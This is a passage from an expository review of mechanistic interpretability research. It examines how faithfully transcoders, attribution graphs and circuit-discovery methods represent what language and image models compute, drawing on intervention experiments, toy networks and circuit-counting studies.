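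The agreement got much worse over further layers. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes became very inaccurate. The researchers suspect the fixed normalisation divisors are responsible. In the original, a change that makes the residual stream larger also raises the divisor, which dampens the change. The copy lacks this damping because its divisor stays the same.

Larger transcoders reconstructed 18L's activations more accurately, but on this test their directions were slightly worse and their sizes were further off. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism, and toy networks show that a transcoder can learn an entirely different one. Attention was frozen in both models, so the test didn't count errors caused by freezing it.

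### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a task that Arora and colleagues later studied in Llama's neurons. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut alongside this route.

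The researchers inhibited one group of features at a time and measured the others. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the Texas features. These effects on intermediate features support the two separate branches in the graph. The steering experiments on Llama measured only the final answer.

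The researchers then tried to change the state without changing the question:

1. They made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the features for California.
2. They ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features.
3. They read the original model's answer, which was now "Sacramento".

Replacing the Texas features with California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which suggests that the Texas features were not just a by-product of answering "Austin". The experiment is weaker evidence that Haiku looked up California's capital, because the California features might make "Sacramento" more likely whatever the question. Making the same swap in a prompt that asks for something else, such as a state's largest city, would test this. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals,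 which is some evidence for the lookup.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) use this experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* as an example of a partly independent check. The features belong to the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer, so a transcoder that badly misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

The swap can't confirm an arrow's weight. To change Haiku's answers, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero, and to activate new features far more strongly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They think such strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the arrows from those features understate what the mechanism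 contributes.

Interventions on an addition problem gave more mixed results. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one route in the graph finds the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the first route but left the estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a last digit of 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which route would change, but it didn't predict the new digit.

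Researchers can also test where a feature has its effect. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph included features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features and activated one for "green" at each position in turn. The last word was affected only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for possible rhymes at the line break in about half of the poems they examined.

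These examples were all selected from cases where the method succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even on those prompts the graphs explained only a small part of what the model did.

### Frozen attention as an omitted variable

Some of the failures occur because the graphs don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information about "Sally" moving from the first mention to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the same word, but not why the model attended to "Sally". In smaller models, induction heads attend to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

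The graph doesn't account for changes in attention weights. Suppose the weight on "Sally" is 0.9 and the information it carries would add 5 to the score at full weight. The arrow from "Sally" is then 4.5, which is correct as long as attention stays fixed. Without the first "Aunt", the weight might be only 0.1 and the contribution 0.5, so changing that word would lower the score by 4. Because the graph keeps the weight at 0.9, it attributes none of this drop to the first "Aunt".

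The same problem arises when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that option, which is the important part. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that were active on the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they mattered, but the graph didn't connect them to the choice.

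The standard interventions used to test these graphs also freeze attention patterns, so they can't reveal an effect that a node has by changing those patterns. A graph can therefore agree perfectly with its test while both omit the decisive step. To find the missing step, a researcher has to change the node and let the attention patterns respond.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. If so, graphs may be least complete on the unusual prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

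A transcoder's errors depend on the prompt and on earlier activations, so they can't be treated as a separate cause the way Wright could treat his remainder D. Suppose a feature receives 6 from other features and 4 from an error node, and all of this input ultimately comes from one word. Removing the word lowers the feature's input by 10. The graph has no arrow from the word to the error node, so it predicts a fall of only 6.

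Errors in different layers may also have a common cause. If the transcoder lacks a feature for some concept, it may miss that concept at every layer. The graph will then contain several error nodes with no arrows between them, although changing the concept would alter them all. Such a graph probably violates Dong's rule for causal diagrams, that variables without causes in the diagram must be independent.

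Graphs also omit inactive features, in this case because all the arrows leading out of them are zero. For example, Haiku suppresses its "can't answer" features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan. Ablating whatever suppresses these features could make the model less likely to answer, but the graph doesn't show this.

Comparing Michael Jordan with an invented person revealed the missing features, but the researchers had to guess that this comparison would be useful. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more generally for features that become active after a single ablation. This search would still miss a feature if two nodes each suppress it strongly enough to keep it off. For example, if a feature receives 5 from the form of the question and −8 from each of two other nodes, removing either node leaves its input at −3, so it stays off.

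*DifFRACT* avoids part of the problem by tracing a feature's input before the cutoff, so a researcher can make a graph for an inactive feature. In the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], the graph for a cat feature included a suppressing feature, which was active on the word "dog" and had negative arrows to cat features. On prompts for a dog, reversing the suppressing feature produced no cats in 36 images, and inhibiting the dog features produced one. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined experiment used weaker interventions than the separate ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that inhibiting the dog features and releasing the cat features both mattered.

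### Explaining where attention goes

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of the missing account of attention. A head's score for an earlier position is the dot product of a query and a key, so if both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of a feature at the earlier position, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on the head. A large term means that the two features together draw the head's attention to the earlier position. The full formula also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

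Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads each arrow passed through. Two distant features can be connected through many sequences of heads. With 10 heads in each layer and the option of skipping each layer's heads, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, routes through five layers. They therefore placed sparse-autoencoder features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer of heads. However, arrows through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may be accurate only for very small changes.

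This method explained "Aunt Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", heads that match first names with titles bring in information from "Aunt", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name, and specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of selected heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

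The researchers had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally", much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore make a group of heads look more necessary than it is in an ordinary run.

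In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to option B because of features that mark a correct answer. Moving these features to another option changed Haiku's choice. But the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

An attribution graph that adds all the attention heads together can show similar arrows even when the mechanisms differ. For example, Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the decisive features receive input from "banana", but different heads carry the information. One set responds when the colour matches the fruit, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input that directs these heads' attention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

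Kamath and colleagues explain a head's attention scores, but the weight a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head can attend to only two words, whose scores are 4 and 0. The first receives about 98% of the attention. If the second word's score rises to 4, the first word's share falls to 50%, although none of the terms in its own score has changed. A researcher can inspect the other positions' scores, but the method doesn't automatically identify which of them are important.

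The number of feature pairs is another difficulty, since 100 active features at each of two positions form 10,000 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when the query and key line up within one of these parts.

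### Pairwise ablations in an image model

The test in *DifFRACT* lets attention change when a feature is removed. The model it studies, FLUX.1[schnell], processes an image and its text prompt in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for both streams in the model's first 16 blocks and built 86 graphs, each for one target feature. In each graph, they chose the 30 features with the most influence on other features, which gave 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs. They removed one feature at a time from the original model, at a single position, and measured how the inputs to the other 29 changed.

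The predicted influence had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the measured effect for targets in the image stream, and 0.55 for targets in the text stream. The correlation varied between graphs, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image targets and from 0.32 to 0.73 for text targets. In two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58.

These correlations are close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found, even though this test was harder because the rest of the network could react. But the influences are still unsigned, and the effects of pairs with similar predictions could differ tenfold or more. The graphs were therefore better at picking out the strongest connections than at ranking the weaker ones. The 86 targets came from the researchers' case studies, so they aren't a random sample of features.

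The results also show that the accounting gives little information about the effects of changes. The table gives averages for the two kinds of target. The shares come from the pruned graphs and exclude constants.

| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Share from error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Rank correlation with ablation | 0.68 | 0.55 |

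The text graphs explained far more of their targets' inputs but predicted the ablations less accurately, perhaps partly because they contained more weak connections, which are hard to rank. Still, someone who judged the graphs by their error nodes would have wrongly trusted the text graphs more.

A practical test compared the graphs with a simpler way of choosing which features to inhibit. FLUX.1[schnell] often gives an object its usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, as with "a white stop sign". The researchers inhibited a feature for red and three others, which they chose either from the red feature's graph or because they were often active at the same time as the red feature. Inhibiting the features from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for the co-active features, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Inhibiting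 the features from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

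## Toy networks whose true mechanism is known

Researchers choose the mechanism of a toy network, so they can compare an attribution graph with the correct one. They can't do this when a graph of Haiku fails a test, because nobody has a complete account of how Haiku produces "Austin" from a prompt about Dallas. Two toy networks show how a transcoder can fit a network's outputs while computing them by different steps.

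### A repeated data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. It has two ReLU neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If x₁ is 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. If x₁ is −0.4, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4, so y₁ is 0.4 in both cases. Each output depends on only one input. In the training data, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and a transcoder easily learned the same solution as the network.

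Olah then repeated one data point, p, which has a 1 in each of its first three positions and zeros everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for it:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are constants. The feature becomes active when this sum is high enough and writes p to the output. No part of the original network responds to p as a whole.

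Training penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once, and this feature reduces that penalty. The faithful solution needs three active features to process p, one for each nonzero input, while the new feature can process p alone. If p is 5% of the data, this lowers the average number of active features by 0.1. Olah found that memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

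To make the saving, the transcoder also had to stop its other features from being active on p. The features for the first three inputs had rotated so that they stayed off there. A made-up transcoder with three inputs, none of them ever negative, illustrates the consequences. One feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to all three outputs. Another adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) to y₁, and y₂ and y₃ have matching features of their own. This transcoder is correct at p and whenever only one input is above zero. But it goes badly wrong if we start at p and set x₃ to 0:

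| | Outputs at p | Outputs with x₃ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Made-up transcoder | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

An attribution graph of this transcoder at p would contain paths from x₂ and x₃ to y₁, although the original network has no such connections.

### Matching the gradients

The same mistake appears in the Jacobian, the matrix that lists the gradient of every output with respect to every input. At p, the original network's Jacobian for the first three inputs has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the made-up transcoder's Jacobian, all nine entries are 1. Olah saw the same kind of difference in the trained transcoder, where some outputs had nonzero gradients with respect to inputs that should have been irrelevant to them.

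For a single layer, the Jacobian is a better guide to the mechanism than the raw weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the calculation or the Jacobian. The Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together on each data point.

Olah therefore added a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the two Jacobians. For the made-up transcoder at p, the penalty would be 6, or 1 for each of the six entries off the diagonal. Calculating whole Jacobians would take too long for a large model, so Olah multiplied both by the same random vector and compared the results. For the vector (1, −1, 1), the original gives (1, −1, 1), the transcoder gives (1, 1, 1), and the squared difference is 4. Averaged over all eight vectors of 1s and −1s, the squared difference is 6, the same as in the full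 comparison.

This penalty removed the feature for p, although the features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and foresees two difficulties. A transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by using barely active features with large weights, which would change its gradients while adding little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match may also be the wrong goal for a network in superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains small traces of them even when they are absent from the input.

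### Two steps drawn as one

Olah thought that an ordinary transcoder could differ only so much from the network's mechanism, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to reproduce each layer's output. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to produce the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since its first-layer features can also write the second layer's output.

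Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what happens with this freedom. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to calculate (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

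h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. Neuron i is 1 only if both sums are 1.

The researchers trained two kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The first, with a separate transcoder for each layer, reconstructed both outputs perfectly, and its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the network's second layer does. The second, a cross-layer transcoder, was just as accurate, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was active on any input. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other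 four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled that XOR's intermediate values.

The resulting graph shows one step where the network takes two. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. Ablating e in the network lowers i to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the cross-layer graph, i depends only on features that read the original inputs, so ablating e should leave i at 1.

Both toy transcoders are equivalent models of their networks in the path analysis sense. They fit the same data with a different causal structure, as a chain and a fork can. A low reconstruction error therefore can't reveal the mistake, but an intervention can.

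### Why the shortcut costs so little

The sparsity penalty may not discourage a lookup table, even though a lookup table usually needs more features than a calculation in steps, because extra decoders (the vectors that a feature uses to write to each layer) add little to the penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so extra decoders add nothing. Others penalize the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoders, which is √N for N decoders of length 1.

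A first-layer feature with an activation of 1 and a decoder of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1. Giving it a second decoder of the same length, so that it can also write to the second layer, raises the penalty to √2, or about 1.41. Adding a separate second-layer feature instead would bring the total to 2. A feature that writes to nine layers incurs a penalty of 3, compared with 9 for nine separate features. Nothing in the training objective favors keeping the intermediate step.

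Lange and colleagues suggested penalizing each decoder separately or letting features write only to the next few layers, but they hadn't tested either. A commenter who had tried something like the first idea on the language model Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the shortcut also occurs in language models, a cross-layer transcoder should have unusually many active features in its early layers. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer in the same way, the number of active features was similar across layers.

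They also compared attribution graphs of Gemma 2 2B. With separate transcoders, the contributions to the predicted token built up steadily from layer to layer, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different projects, so other differences in training may explain some of this contrast.

Neither result proves that steps are missing. Sometimes several layers only strengthen the same feature, and cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent such a feature once, in an early layer. To distinguish this from a missing step, a researcher has to ablate what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only reinforces the feature, but in the Boolean network the same ablation stops the network from producing the correct answer.

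One example comes closer to such a test. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the graph from separate transcoders, features for forms of the word "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering the verb-list features changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph has no such features and suggests that the model memorised the text. The steering is good evidence that the verb-list features influence Gemma's output, but it doesn't establish that the model needs them to recall the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be the right one.

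### Objections to the Boolean example

One commenter wanted to see an input for which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong output, such as one with values other than 1 and −1. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange welcomed the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school.

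The Boolean function illustrates Lange's point. A single layer can calculate it with four neurons, one for each input that makes it true. One neuron is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others reverse the signs of a and b, of c and d, or of all four. Their sum equals i, the two-layer network's output, whenever all inputs are between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two networks can disagree only outside that range. For example, if a is 3 and the other inputs are 0, the two-layer network outputs 1 and the single layer outputs 0. Testing with fractional inputs could therefore fail to distinguish the networks, whereas ablating e reveals the difference.

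Another commenter argued that a one-layer explanation could also be faithful, since one layer can do the whole calculation. Lange disagreed because the actual network uses two steps, and a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solved the problem. The same commenter thought the licence example showed only that the transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the training objective encourages the transcoder to miss features of this kind.

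How serious the error is depends on what the graph is for. Someone who wants to predict the Boolean network's outputs on ordinary inputs can use the one-step graph without losing accuracy. But people usually read attribution graphs to find out which intermediate steps matter, and this graph leaves those steps out.

### Transcoders and neurons in Gemma 3

The true mechanism of a large language model is unknown, but researchers can still compare a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues did this in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* for 18L, the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing experiments. In their preliminary results, larger transcoders seemed to match the MLP's Jacobian less well. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas an MLP may respond to many more.

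They also criticised transcoders for splitting arithmetic into separate features for individual sums, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. These features may give the right answers, but other research suggests that models represent numbers in a geometric arrangement that lets one simple operation handle many sums.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) investigated which features account for the match. They picked out "neuron features", which read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone did equally well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of several Gemma 3 models, using the MLP's own most active neurons, with no training, gave similarities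 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders'.

Neuron features made up about 9% of that transcoder's features but 64% of its activations. Many of the other features seemed to depend on the random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each on the same layer from different starting weights, only about 22,000 features appeared in both.

The remaining features may still be useful, since many of them recognise specific word pairs, such as "social security", which single neurons in Gemma 3 4B hardly ever do. But a feature can recognise a concept in the input without the MLP using that concept in its calculation. The comparison also covers only gradients, so it doesn't measure how well a transcoder predicts the effect of a full ablation.

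The same study offers some support for the idea that cross-layer transcoders skip steps. In two of these transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that wrote more to later layers were less like any neuron, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93. This evidence is weak because a feature that several layers really calculate together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

A more controlled experiment used a real MLP as the answer key. Shabalin and Piotrowski took layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and trained new MLPs of the same design to imitate its outputs. They then counted how many of the original neurons had a close match in the copy:

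| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons with a match |
|---|---|
| 10,240 (same as the original) | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The smallest copy accounted for about 85% of the variance in the layer's output, even though it reproduced almost none of the original neurons.

### Guaranteed limits on the error

A Jacobian describes very small changes. To study larger ones, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, estimated how far a layer and its replacement can differ over a region of inputs that covers synonym swaps. They calculated an upper limit on the largest difference and searched for bad cases to get a lower limit. Both limits rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the growing error isn't just a result of an overly cautious upper limit. Transcoders generally did worse than sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of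 reconstructing their own input.

Training one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders specifically for this test lowered the upper limit by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest when the words changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful replacement model should change in those cases too.

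### A language model with known features

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model that has the structure that transcoders are used to find. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but at most eight of them can be active on any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could identify with 86.6% accuracy which texts would activate it, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

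The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, giving each as many features as the layer has neurons and allowing eight to be active at a time. The transcoder's error was 0.01 and the sparse autoencoder's was 0.038, on a scale where 0 is perfect. For every neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder also did better than the sparse autoencoder when the researchers changed the number of active features or the way of selecting them.

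This supports using transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders to study computation, but the average similarity of 0.709 between the true vectors and the transcoder's closest ones corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The mismatch was this large even though the transcoder could have represented every neuron exactly and its error was tiny. The average could include some neurons that it recovered almost perfectly and others that it missed. About 3.5% of the model's neurons were almost never active, too few to explain the mismatch.

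Korznikov and colleagues compared vectors within one layer and didn't draw attribution graphs from the transcoder, so the effect of such errors on a path through several layers remains unmeasured. Their model would suit that experiment. In 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 of the model's own neurons kept at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. A researcher could draw a transcoder graph for the same prompts and check it against these circuits, neuron by neuron.

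## Many circuits that pass the same test

A network can contain many different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and a researcher who finds one may miss the others. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted every such circuit in a network that had learned XOR and was small enough to search completely. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

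### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues made the count using two strategies that researchers also use on large models. The first was to find circuits and then interpret them. They tested every sub-network, kept those that gave the right answers, and assigned a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron. They considered an interpretation consistent if the gates fitted the neurons' activations.

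This left many ways to interpret each neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 if both inputs are false, 0.4 if one is true and 0.9 if both are true. The neuron calculates OR if any output above 0.2 counts as true, but AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Three neurons with eight possible readings each would allow up to 512 combinations.

The second strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for places where the network might carry it out. XOR can mean "a or b, but not both", or "a without b, or b without a", and each version has its own intermediate values. A mapping assigns each intermediate value to a group of neurons. Testing a mapping means applying activation patching to those neurons and checking whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. For two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings passed, so many explanations can pass even a test that uses interventions.

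The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. A layer of 3 neurons has 7 non-empty subsets, while a layer of 10 has 1,023. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports many more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers, and only a weak link between training for sparsity and having a single circuit. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions together, probably because each circuit had to produce more correct outputs.

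The tests were lenient. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a sub-network that answered at random would get all of them right one time in 16. The free choice of cutoffs also made it easy to fit a gate to a neuron. A test on a language model can use hundreds of prompts and compare the probabilities of thousands of tokens, which should exclude many accidental solutions, but a language model also has far more sub-networks.

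### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits. They gave every edge a switch and trained the switches to keep as few edges as possible while still producing the right answers and leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

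On the indirect-object task, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

The researchers then collected 20 circuits, with an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits still had only 20 edges in common, so the penalty isn't the main reason for the differences. Changing the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer also changed its circuits, just as testing order mattered in the small network with two redundant nodes.

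Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the number of possible circuits. If many edges each add a little to the score of the right name, different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges out of 100, and a set's total only has to favour the right name. They conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are present and active whenever the model runs normally.

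### A right answer from an opposing head

The smallest circuit they found is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

Yet head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to work against the right answer. It lowers the score of the name it attends to, which in the full model is mostly the right name. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention fairly evenly. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence and the right name once, so a head that lowers a name's score at each appearance would lower the wrong name's score more. If this is how the circuit works, it gets the right answer by a method that GPT-2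 does not use.

The two large circuits have a similar problem. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the network, but accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. If the second circuit worked independently, the network should still have answered correctly. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when other parts of the network are removed.

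A stricter test also made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran another search method several times with different random starts. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Chen and colleagues think the extra shared edges preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task, but the stricter test could equally have excluded circuits that reach the right name by accident.

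### Different edges, one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits using prompts from these bands and a mixed control group.

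Word frequency explains little of the variation between circuits. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, so at first the models seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. But the difference was small. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Most of the variation appeared even when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words from the same band.

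They then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They added these edges to the core shared by all bands and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. A larger core, made of edges shared by most bands, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words gave no reliable sign of separate computations.

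The same methods could detect a real difference in small transformers trained on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuits differed in both structure and performance.

This is good evidence that the Pythia models have no separate mechanism for copying rare words, but weaker evidence that they have only one mechanism for copying. Two methods of copying could both work on rare and common words, so each circuit would pass the test on the other's words. The experiment also did not test for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

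The two studies are hard to compare because they ablated edges differently. The copying experiment replaced the activations on removed edges with activations from a prompt that differed only in the repeated words, which preserved most of the network's ordinary activity. Chen and colleagues set removed edges to zero, so a circuit had to work without that activity. When the Pythia researchers also tried zeros, the accuracy of their circuits in the larger models fell to near chance. Both studies give reason not to treat a list of edges as the mechanism. The copying results favour the view that the circuits contain different pieces of a common mechanism, while the three-edge circuit suggests that a search can also assemble a mechanism that the full model does not use.

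*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found that a common way of testing edges hides these differences. If any edge leaving a node belongs to the circuit, the test keeps all the edges leaving that node. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Arora and colleagues test their neuron graphs by ablating whole neurons, which has a similar weakness.

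### Ablations that cancel

A search can produce a misleading circuit by removing important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose an output of 2 is the sum of three contributions: 2 from A, 5 from B and −5 from C. A circuit that contains only A has a perfect faithfulness score of 1, because ablating B and C together changes nothing. But ablating B alone lowers the output to −3, and ablating C alone raises it to 7. Someone who relied on the circuit would expect no change in either case.

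The more nodes there are, the easier it is to find sets whose effects cancel. A search that rewards small circuits with right answers will find these sets whenever they help, even if nobody is looking for cancellation. It can even produce a circuit that does better than the full model, by removing the nodes that support other answers.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each part connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

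In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models and largely reproduced the reduction in size. The circuits looked interpretable too. The researcher then ran four tests of whether the circuits described what the models did.

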